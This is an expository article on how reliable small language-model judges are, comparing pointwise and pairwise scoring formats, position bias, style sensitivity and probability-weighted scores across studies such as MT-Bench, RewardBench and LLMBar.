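# Scoring formats and the reliability of small language-model judges

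## What small judges do and how their reliability is measured

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score a piece of text or compare two pieces, usually answers written by other language models. Researchers turned to such judges because open-ended answers have no single correct wording. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer but not whether a travel blog post is engaging, and human graders are slow and expensive. A judge returns a score or a choice in seconds. Developers now use these results to rank models and to supply the reward signal when they train new ones.

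*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set out the formats that most later work adapts. In single-answer grading, the judge rates one answer from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading adds a trusted solution to the prompt, and a fourth variant tells the judge to reason through its own solution before comparing answers. The main judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. On votes where neither side declared a tie, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. That result did a lot to make the method respectable, but it doesn't show whether a much smaller model can do the same job.

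The term "small judge" refers to models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The most obvious reason to use one is cost. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) give the cost of a commercial judge as N(αB_in + βB), where N is the number of answers, B_in is the prompt length in tokens (word fragments), B is the maximum reply length, and α and β are the prices per input and output token. They argue that beyond about ten thousand answers, this cost becomes a bottleneck for training methods that need constant feedback. They add that providers change hosted models without notice, whereas a small model can run unchanged on a single local graphics card. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), who are building an AI coach for dental hygiene students, want local models so that patient information need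 not leave the institution. In some training schemes, a small model judges its own answers, so the judge is necessarily small.

A judge's prompt contains instructions, the question, the answer or answers, and a required form for the verdict. In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They tell it not to favour an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant, and to give a short explanation followed by a single letter in double square brackets. A program searches the reply for that letter, and if the judge writes something else, there is no verdict. This seldom happens with judges of this size. Laddha and colleagues could read a verdict in at least 99.7% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Some prompts also include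 a rubric, which is a set of written criteria, often with a description of each score level.

### What a printed score hides

A language model does not produce a score directly. It computes a raw number z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here t is one candidate token, the sum runs over all tokens u, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. Decoding software then picks one token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one, and at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities.

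How repeatable a judge looks depends on the decoding setting as well as on the model. Suppose a judge scores an answer from 1 to 5, with probabilities of 0.40 for "4", 0.35 for "3", 0.15 for "5" and 0.10 for "2". At temperature 0 it prints "4", as it would for an answer where "4" had a probability of 0.98, and a reader of the output could not tell the two cases apart. At temperature 1 it prints "4" for the first answer only 40% of the time, and two repeats match with probability 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.10², just under a third.

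### Agreement and consistency

Agreement is how often, or how closely, a judge's verdicts match human labels or a known correct answer. Consistency is how closely the verdicts match each other across repeats, swapped answer order or different formats. A judge that scores everything 3 is perfectly consistent, but its scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. When Zheng and colleagues added three example judgments to GPT-4's prompt, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They kept the plain prompt as their default, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

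Studies often use three measures of agreement. One is accuracy, which applies when each pair of answers has a label for the better one. It is the share of pairs the judge gets right, with a tie counted as half, so guessing scores 50%.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share that would match if each rater kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. If 90% of the answers in a test are correct, a judge that calls every answer correct has an accuracy of 90% but a kappa of 0. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that the verdicts of two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, matched on 76% of questions. Their kappa was only 0.51, because about 51% of the verdicts would have matched by chance.

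Spearman correlation suits numerical scores. It correlates two rankings of the same answers, one by the judge's scores and one by the human scores. With no tied ranks, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation. Because only order counts, a judge that scores every answer 20 points too high can still reach 1.

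The most common check of consistency is to swap the two answers and see whether the judge still picks the same one. Failures often come from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two near-equivalent answers. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in 50.0% of cases and the second in 1.2%, which is a bias, whereas an even split would have pointed to noise. The test was deliberately hard, since the answers were so similar that even a person might not prefer either.

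A second check repeats the identical prompt. Yagubyan did this 50 times per question at temperature 1, with the order of the answers randomised, and defined the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the majority verdict. The flip rate averaged 13.6% over the two OpenAI models but varied widely by question. On roughly a third of questions the verdict never changed, while on one question 56% of verdicts differed from the majority. Neither model counts as a 7B to 13B judge, and the answer pairs were deliberately close in quality.

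The last check is transitivity. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. The measure is the share of triples in which the three preferences don't form a cycle. A judge that guesses at random is transitive 75% of the time, because only two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle.

None of these measures is enough alone, as three hypothetical judges show. The third judge scores 50% on a test where length is unrelated to quality.

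| Judge | Same verdict on repeats | Same verdict after swap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always names the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always names the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 50% |

### One hundred pairs, three percentages

Suppose we test a judge on 100 labelled pairs, showing it the two answers in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 60 pairs, and that answer is correct in 45 of those 60. In the other 40 pairs, its choice changes with the order.

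The judge gives stable verdicts on 60 of the 100 pairs, so its consistency is 60%. If the 40 flips count as ties, worth half a point each, its accuracy is (45 + 20) / 100, or 65%. On the stable pairs alone, its accuracy is 45 / 60, or 75%. A paper could correctly report any of these three figures as its main result.

The 65% can also be read as the average of the judge's accuracy in the two orders. When the judge must choose and its verdict flips with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so counting the pair as half correct gives the same result as averaging. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, report that average, with consistency under swapping in a separate column. If C is consistency and S is accuracy on the stable pairs, where the verdict does not flip, overall accuracy is C × S + (1 − C) /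 2. With C at 60%, overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%, even if the judge is right on every stable pair. A judge with 65% overall accuracy might be fully consistent and right 65% of the time, or stable on only 30% of pairs and right on all of those.

Dropping the flips flatters a judge that flips a lot. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the human vote 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 83%, counting only votes without a tie. Once they included ties, and counted flips as ties, the figures fell to 64% and 54%. A gap of four points had become one of ten. (Under this second count a judge's tie is right only if the human also declared a tie, so it is stricter than giving half credit, and chance is 33%.)

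### Two small judges that repeat themselves

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured both agreement and consistency in two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote three answers to each of 100 questions on facts, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each judge then scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

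Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their Spearman correlations with the average human score were 0.258 and 0.303, respectively. Llama-3-8B was more consistent but less accurate, missing the human score by 27.7 points on average, mostly by scoring too high, compared with 18.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.481) than either did with the average human score, so agreement between two small judges is weak evidence that they are right.

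The low correlations are averages over very different tasks. On factual questions both judges did fairly well, with Pearson correlations (which compare the scores themselves, not their ranks) of 0.592 for Llama-3-8B and 0.678 for Qwen2.5-7B. On mathematics the correlation was 0.506 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.026, or almost none, for Llama-3-8B. Each figure is based on 60 answers.

Tiwari does not give the temperature of the judges, and near-perfect repeatability is almost automatic at a low temperature, so the 97.3% may reflect the decoding software more than the model. The answers all came from one tiny, outdated model, and the judges might do better or worse on the more fluent text they usually have to score. The nine human raters correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, which is surprisingly high for people grading free text, so noisy human labels do not explain the low agreement. Despite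 its limits, the study supports its central finding that high repeatability and low agreement can occur together in judges of this size, because both occurred in its results. DeShong and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to assess the two separately.

### The test sets

Four collections of human-checked data come up again and again in experiments on judges.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four core sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. It was designed to test reward models, whose scores guide training, but researchers also use it to test prompted judges. Performance is measured by accuracy, with chance at 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

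Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, with about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers. "Agreement on MT-Bench" can mean agreement with those experts or with other models. Laddha and colleagues, for instance, had small judges score MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with those of two far larger models.

LLMBar, by Zeng and colleagues, contains 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In 319 of these pairs, the wrong answer tends to look better because its tone or format is more polished, and judges built on ChatGPT and Llama-2-70B could do worse than chance on them. The labels are unusually reliable: experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs, compared with 63% on MT-Bench with ties included.

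*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) contains human ratings of 1,600 summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles. Raters scored each summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and researchers usually report how well a judge's scores correlate with those ratings. In SummEval, "consistency" means that a summary is factually faithful to its article, not that a judge repeats its verdicts.

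The hard chat section of RewardBench consists of all 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 pairs from MT-Bench. If a format helps on both LLMBar and that section, the two results therefore amount to roughly one test.

### Transfer and headroom

A format change transfers when it helps both a large judge and a small one on the same test. Measuring transfer therefore requires comparing the two judges' gains, where each gain is the judge's score with the change minus its score without it. A small judge's good score under the new format is not enough to show transfer, because the judge may have scored just as well under the old one.

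Comparing the sizes of two gains is harder, because a weak judge has more room to improve. Suppose a new format raises a large judge's accuracy from 90% to 93% and a small one's from 60% to 70%. The small judge gains more points, but its errors fall by 25% while the large judge's fall by 30%, so the point gains alone don't show that the format suits small judges better.

Laddha and colleagues gave judges a question, the correct answer and a student model's solution, and asked them to call the solution correct or incorrect, either in at most ten tokens or after reasoning at length. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 77.5% to 86.6%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 86.8% to 83.7% and Qwen3-8B's fell from 89.0% to 87.4%. In the long condition, Qwen3-8B ran as a thinking model, which is trained to produce a long reasoning trace before it answers. The only judge that improved had started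 about ten points behind the others, and its score with reasoning was still below Qwen3-8B's short-answer score.

Headroom cannot be the only explanation, though. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, started at 77.7%, nearly the same as the larger model. It had about as much room to improve, but it lost 0.8 points.

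## Scoring one answer or comparing two

A prompt for a judge can contain one answer or two. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. In pairwise ranking, it sees two answers and names the better one. In pairwise scoring, it sees two answers and gives each a number, and the answer with the higher number wins.

| Format | A minimal prompt | Calls for n answers |
|---|---|---|
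| Pointwise scoring | "Rate this answer to the question from 1 to 9." | n |
| Pairwise ranking | "Which answer to the question is better, A or B?" | n(n − 1) |
| Pairwise scoring | "Rate answer A and answer B to the question, each from 1 to 9." | n(n − 1) |

The pairwise count includes two calls for each pair, one in each order, to guard against position bias. With two answers, every format takes two calls, although a pairwise prompt is longer. With 16 answers, pointwise scoring takes 16 calls and either pairwise format takes 240. With 100 answers, the counts are 100 and 9,900.

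Sorting reduces the number of comparisons. Once a judge has preferred A to B and B to C, a sorting algorithm can rank A above C without comparing them. Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs at most 49 comparisons to put 16 answers in order. Skipping comparisons is safe only if the judge's preferences are transitive. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B, so sorting is somewhat riskier with the smaller model.

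### The case for comparing

To score answers well, a judge must have a stable idea of what a 6 means and apply it to every answer, even when it sees the answers in separate prompts. A comparison doesn't require a fixed scale, because the judge only has to assess the two answers against each other. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) note that people often find it easier to choose between two options than to score each one, and ask whether the same is true of language models.

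*Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) adds a statistical argument for comparing answers. Nobody knows in advance what share of answers deserves a 6, so a judge that gives many 6s isn't necessarily making a mistake. But when a judge compares two answers in random order, the first should win half the time. Any departure from half is a bias, which a researcher can correct without human labels.

Both arguments assume that the judge can read two answers without mixing them up and weigh their differences by importance. A judge that can't do this may use a simpler rule, such as picking the longer or more confidently worded answer. If so, comparison should help strong judges most and might hurt weak ones.

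### Three formats on the same pairs

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested all three formats on the same pairs with four judges. The judges were GPT-4o (a large OpenAI model from 2024), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B (trained specifically to judge). The pairs came from RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human raters were unanimous. Scores ranged from 1 to 9. In the pairwise formats, they gave each judge every pair in both orders, so all three formats used two calls per pair.

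Wang and colleagues ran each judge with and without a short explanation before its verdict, and took both the most likely score and the probability-weighted score, giving four variants of each format. The table shows the accuracy of the best variant in each case, in percent.

| Judge | Test | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
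| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 79.3 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | RewardBench | 72.1 | 71.0 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 83.6 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 81.5 | 82.6 | 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 74.0 | 80.4 | 73.5 |

Moving from pointwise scoring to pairwise ranking raises GPT-4o's score on RewardBench by 2.5 points but lowers Llama-3.1-8B's by 5.1 and Mistral-7B's by 8.2. Prometheus-2-7B also did best with pointwise scoring. Wang and colleagues conclude that a judge must be more powerful to make use of the second answer. Much stronger large models than GPT-4o have appeared since, and the gap may be different with them.

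On MT-Bench, pairwise ranking still helps only GPT-4o, but pairwise scoring raises Mistral-7B from 74.0% to 80.4%, the largest gain from comparison in the table. Llama-3.1-8B gains 1.1 points, which is about one standard error on a test of this size and may be noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing two scores acts as a small reasoning step, which the judge skips when it only names a winner. This would explain why small judges do better with pairwise scoring than with pairwise ranking, though no experiment in the paper isolates the effect.

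Pointwise scoring's lead on RewardBench also depends on one section, hard chat. The total is a plain average of four sections, so hard chat counts for a quarter of it, although its 456 pairs are only 15% of all pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two formats tie on ordinary chat at 95.8%. Pairwise scoring is 5.7 points ahead on reasoning, 1.9 behind on safety and almost 14 behind on hard chat. Without hard chat, pairwise scoring would lead by 87.4% to 86.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and by 81.6% to 79.7% for Mistral-7B.

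The advantage of pointwise scoring also depends on access to the token probabilities. If we take only the most likely score, pairwise scoring does better for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on both test sets, with and without an explanation. The most likely score is a whole number, so two answers scored separately often tie. Without an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs and GPT-4o on 17%, and each tie earns only half a point. Someone who can see only the text output of a 7B or 8B judge is therefore probably better off asking for two scores in one prompt, unless polished but wrong answers are a particular worry.

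### Worse than a coin toss

On hard chat, Llama-3.1-8B got about 45% of the pairs right with pairwise scoring and 58.8% with pointwise scoring. Mistral-7B got about 40% right with pairwise scoring. Guessing would get 50% on average, and with 456 pairs the standard error is about 2.3 points. Bad luck could just about explain Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise score, but it is very unlikely to explain Mistral-7B's.

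A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would be right around 50% of the time. A judge that does worse must be detecting a real difference between them and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Most pairs in this section are the misleading ones from LLMBar, and polish is easiest to notice next to a plainer answer. Pointwise scoring removes that contrast, but 58.8% is still poor. GPT-4o is more accurate overall but has the same weakness, dropping from 79.8% with pointwise scoring to 70.8% with pairwise scoring. With pairwise ranking, it is about as accurate as with pointwise scoring (79.4%).

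Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *The Comparative Trap*, using the 319 misleading LLMBar pairs. GPT-3.5 judged 52% of them correctly with pointwise scoring and 36% with pairwise ranking. GPT-4o judged 88% and 86% correctly, so most of the pairwise penalty had disappeared. On the ordinary chat pairs of RewardBench, GPT-3.5 did better with pairwise ranking (88%) than with pointwise scoring (76%). The pointwise results used probability-weighted scores, so ties can't explain this reversal.

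Two researchers read the explanations behind 100 incorrect pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. In one case, the task was to write a witty headline summarising an article about a study which found that eating spinach can increase intelligence. The judge described "Spinach It To Win" as a bit exaggerated and informal but more engaging, and preferred it to the headline that human raters had chosen. The figure of 64 may be too high, because the researchers knew the verdicts were wrong when they read the explanations, and an explanation can contain a correct criticism by luck. Still, it suggests that the judge often identifies the flaws but weighs them badly.

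Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge first analyse each answer in a separate prompt, without seeing the other. The judge then receives both answers and both analyses and names the better answer. In the version of the comparison prompt that *ReIFE* (2024) reproduces, the judge must put precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and level of detail, and may not call the answers equal.

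Small judges made large gains on the misleading pairs. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 41.4% with plain pairwise ranking to 60.8%, and Llama-2-13B's rose from 32.0% to 41.1%, which is still worse than guessing. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points, from 85.9% to 86.2%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 70.8%, but the paper gives its plain pairwise accuracy as 48.6% in one place and 61.4% in another, so its gain was either about 22 points or about 9.

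As a control, Jeong and colleagues also asked judges to analyze each answer separately while both answers were in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.4% this way, compared with 70.8% when it wrote each analysis in isolation, and GPT-3.5 scored 37.6%, compared with 54.2%. This is fairly direct evidence that having the other answer in the prompt can distort these judges' analysis itself.

PRePair adds only one call per answer, or n calls on top of the n(n − 1) comparisons, because the judge can reuse each analysis in every comparison. The method may also reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.3%, and that of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, fell from 67.2% to 64.1%. Jeong and colleagues give no MT-Bench results for a small open model, so whether small judges lose accuracy too is an open question.

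### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

The LLMBar pairs are extreme cases, and a judge in ordinary use will mostly compare answers that differ in style by accident. Tripathi and colleagues tested how style alone affects a judge's preference. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The model was instructed to keep the facts, figures and even the errors unchanged. They then asked the judge to compare the answers again, and counted a flip if it now preferred the rewritten one.

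Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise ranking and about 9% with pointwise scoring. The judges were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-72B. Averaged over the three styles, the pairwise flip rates were 32.8% and 38.0% for the 3B judges and 37.8% and 32.3% for the large ones, so size made hardly any difference. The experiment included no judges between 7B and 13B, but an 8B judge from the same families would probably not fall far outside that range.

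Pointwise scoring may seem robust partly because it is insensitive, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would also seem robust. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which both answers followed the same formatting instructions, which a simple program could confirm, and differed only in style. Pointwise scores tied in 85% to 93% of these pairs. With pairwise ranking, the judges declared a tie in 2% to 7%, even though the prompt offered that option. A tie is the right verdict here, so the pointwise judges did well. But a scale of 1 to 7 is coarse, and when both answers are good, a judge can reach a tie by giving high marks to everything.

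A better test is whether the scores fall when quality does. In another experiment, the worse answer broke one, two or all three formatting instructions, and in some pairs it also had an assertive tone. The tone hardly changed the accuracy of pointwise scoring, but it made pairwise ranking much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions. The pointwise scores therefore did track quality, so insensitivity can't fully explain why tone had so little effect on them. However, the experiment tested only the 70B and 72B judges. It is more doubtful that smaller judges' scores track quality, because Llama-3.1-8B produced ties on a third of RewardBench pairs, where one answer is better.

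Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge his 29 pairs of answers in two ways, by scoring each answer separately and by picking the better answer in each pair. When scored separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the typical gap within a pair was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. In pairwise ranking, the same models still named winners, and on many questions they named the same winner nearly every time.

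Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice inflates differences that barely exist. The comparison may instead reveal real differences that a ten-point scale can't show once scores are above 9. Without human labels for these pairs, I don't see how to tell from the data which reading is right.

A single comparison between close answers is weak evidence. A majority vote needed an average of 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials, and 15 on the less stable questions. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority winner in 25% of the cases tested. The order of the answers varied at random between repeats, so part of this instability is position bias.

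### Small judges that gain from comparison

Some of the best evidence for comparison comes from small open models, which seems to contradict all this. Liusie and colleagues used Llama-2-chat and FlanT5 models (the latter an older family from Google) to assess the SummEval summaries on each of the four rated qualities. For each article, a judge compared every pair of the 16 summaries in both orders, and each summary was ranked by its share of wins. The pointwise baseline was a short prompt asking for a score from 1 to 10. A third method, G-Eval, is also pointwise but uses detailed prompts and probability-weighted scores. The table shows the Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four qualities.

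| Judge | Short pointwise prompt | G-Eval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| FlanT5-11B | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Comparison does far better than scoring with the short prompt, but that baseline is very weak because the score was a single random draw at temperature 1. With the 7B judge, comparison does worse than G-Eval on three of the four qualities and better on relevance. Comparison has a modest average advantage over G-Eval with the 13B judge and a large one with FlanT5-11B.

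*Aligning with Human Judgement* reports something similar for other small judges. It introduces PairS, a method that ranks answers with a version of merge sort and can keep several candidate rankings open when the judge's choice is uncertain. The tests used two sets of news summaries, SummEval and News Room, and a collection of short stories, HANNA. The correlations with human ratings below are again averaged over the qualities that each test measures.

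| Judge | Test | G-Eval | PairS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | News Room | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | SummEval | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | HANNA | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | News Room | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | SummEval | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | HANNA | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo | News Room | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4-turbo | SummEval | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4-turbo | HANNA | 0.35 | 0.43 |

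The large judge improves with comparison on every test. The small judges improve greatly on News Room, improve little or not at all on SummEval, and get worse on HANNA. To explain the HANNA result, the paper suggests that two long stories are too much text for a 7B model, or that the model favours the longer one. Either explanation would fit the idea that small judges struggle with two answers at once.

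Much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues comes from the pointwise baseline. Comparison looks best against a single printed score from a crude prompt, and small judges use such scores badly. When the pointwise score uses the token probabilities, a 7B judge does about equally well with either method on SummEval, and slightly better with pointwise scoring on RewardBench. The baseline also varies considerably between papers. Llama-2-chat-7B with G-Eval averages 0.27 on SummEval in one paper and 0.16 in the other.

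The number of comparisons also matters. Liusie and colleagues compared each summary with 15 others in both orders, for 30 comparisons, but gave it only one pointwise score. Llama-2-chat-7B was right in 60% to 64% of individual comparisons, depending on the quality being judged. Its respectable ranking came from averaging many weak judgments. Wang and colleagues gave both formats two calls per pair, so comparison had no such advantage in their test.

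The task also matters. The SummEval judge compares summaries of one article on one named quality, and none of the summaries were written to mislead it. RewardBench includes hundreds of pairs in which the worse answer was written to mislead the judge. Comparison can also fail without misleading answers if the task is too hard for the judge. Liusie and colleagues asked models which of two sentences better matched the meaning of a set of structured facts. Llama-2-chat-13B reached a correlation of 0.54, but Llama-2-chat-7B fell to −0.05, below the 0.17 it got by scoring sentences one at a time.

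Correcting for the order of the answers explains less. Wang and colleagues used both orders, so uncorrected position bias can't be why their small judges did badly at pairwise ranking. The PairS results above come from one order per comparison and, if anything, understate the method, since averaging both orders raised Mistral-7B's correlation for coherence on SummEval from 0.26 to 0.33.

### Position bias and the size of the judge

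Liusie and colleagues found more position bias in the larger model of each of the two families they tested. Every pair of SummEval summaries appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first summary 50% of the time. Averaged over two prompts and four qualities, Llama-2-chat-7B was 16 percentage points away from that figure and Llama-2-chat-13B was 22. FlanT5-3B was 8 points away and a larger FlanT5 model was 29. (The paper labels the larger model "7B", a size it doesn't otherwise mention, so this is probably the 11B model.) Most of these judges favoured the second summary.

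The wording of a prompt can matter more than the size of the model. When comparing two summaries for consistency, Llama-2-chat-7B chose the first 17% of the time with one prompt and 56% with another. The prompts were almost identical, except that the second labelled the source text as a passage and asked which summary was more consistent "relative to the passage".

Results from other models show either the opposite or no clear pattern. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its verdict after the answers were swapped more often than GPT-3.5 did. Yagubyan found that the answer shown first won the majority on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini. With 29 questions, the 59% figure is compatible with no overall bias.

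Wang and colleagues' results give an indirect measure of position bias in both small and large judges. A judge that always names the first answer scores 50%, so accuracy near 50% can indicate position bias. In pairwise ranking of ordinary chat pairs, Mistral-7B's printed choices were 51.0% accurate when it gave an explanation before its verdict. Averaging the probabilities behind those choices over both orders raised its accuracy to 79.5%. The probabilities evidently contained a fair amount of information about which answer was better, and position bias most likely kept it from showing in the printed choices. The same change raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.7% to 90.5% and made almost no difference to GPT-4o's (96.9% and 96.2%).

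Parameter count is a poor guide to position bias, because these three models differ in much besides size and the Llama-2 and FlanT5 results show the opposite trend. Anyone using a small judge for comparisons would do better to swap the order of the answers in a few hundred pairs, with the exact prompt they plan to use, and count how often the verdict changes.

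## Reading the score from token probabilities

Before a judge prints a score, it has computed a probability for every score on the scale. Ordinary decoding keeps the most likely score and discards the rest. A program can instead average all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

score = Σ_k k · P(k), where P(k) = p(k) / Σ_j p(j)

Here k runs over the allowed scores, and p(k) is the probability the judge gives to the token for score k. Dividing by the sum over all allowed scores j makes the weights add up to 1. The result is the probability-weighted score, which is the mean of the distribution, while the most likely score is the mode.

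Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5. For the first answer, "4" has a probability of 0.6 and "5" has 0.4. For the second, "4" has 0.6 and "3" has 0.4. At temperature 0 the judge prints "4" both times, so the answers tie. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.4 for the first answer and 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.6 for the second, so the first answer scores higher. The weighting takes no extra calls, because the software computes the probabilities anyway.

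The rescaling matters because some probability usually goes to tokens that aren't scores, such as a line break or the word "The". If "4" and "5" each have a probability of 0.45 and other tokens share the remaining 0.1, the plain sum is 4.05 and the rescaled score is 4.5. Without rescaling, an answer gets a lower score whenever the judge is less likely to begin its reply with a number.

G-Eval, from 2023, is the best-known early use of the method. OpenAI didn't expose GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so G-Eval had GPT-4 score each text 20 times at temperature 1 and estimated the probabilities from those scores. For the first answer above, an average of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.11, which is precise enough to separate 4.4 from 3.6 but not two answers a tenth of a point apart. Sampling also takes 20 replies instead of one. Wang and colleagues note that G-Eval didn't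 test whether the mean did better than the mode.

### Most likely score against weighted score

Wang and colleagues made that comparison with the four judges and two test sets described in the previous section. The weighted score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, where a case is one judge using one format, with or without an explanation, on one part of a test. Weighting raised the overall RewardBench score in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge, format, and explanation or none. The table shows accuracy in percent for pointwise scoring from 1 to 9 without an explanation.

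| Judge | RewardBench, most likely score | RewardBench, weighted score | MT-Bench, most likely score | MT-Bench, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

The gains are smaller when the judge writes an explanation first, because reasoning narrows the distribution. They are also smaller in pairwise scoring, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 75.2% to 76.8% on RewardBench without an explanation, and fell from 82.4% to 81.2% on MT-Bench.

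One possible reason is that pairwise scoring gives a program only part of the distribution. The judge prints its score for the first answer before it computes the probabilities for the second, so those probabilities depend on the first score. Recovering the full distribution on a 9-point scale would require forcing each of the nine possible first scores and reading the probabilities that follow. That is feasible with a local model, but Wang and colleagues used a single run so that they could treat GPT-4o the same way.

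### Ties and longer scales

Nearly all of the gain in pointwise scoring comes from breaking ties. On the RewardBench pairs where the most likely scores tied, weighted scoring ranked the better answer higher 69% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 72% for GPT-4o. These pairs made up 35% of the total for Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for GPT-4o, so breaking the ties should add about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 points, for the small judge and 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, for the large one. The measured gains were 7.1 and 4.0 points. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

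The small judge gains more than GPT-4o because it ties twice as often. Its probabilities are no more informative than GPT-4o's, and they are slightly less informative on the tied pairs.

Lengthening the scale, a simpler way to try to reduce ties, does little to improve the printed score. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. Accuracy barely changed for Llama (72.2% to 72.0%) and fell for GPT-4o (84.0% to 81.7%).

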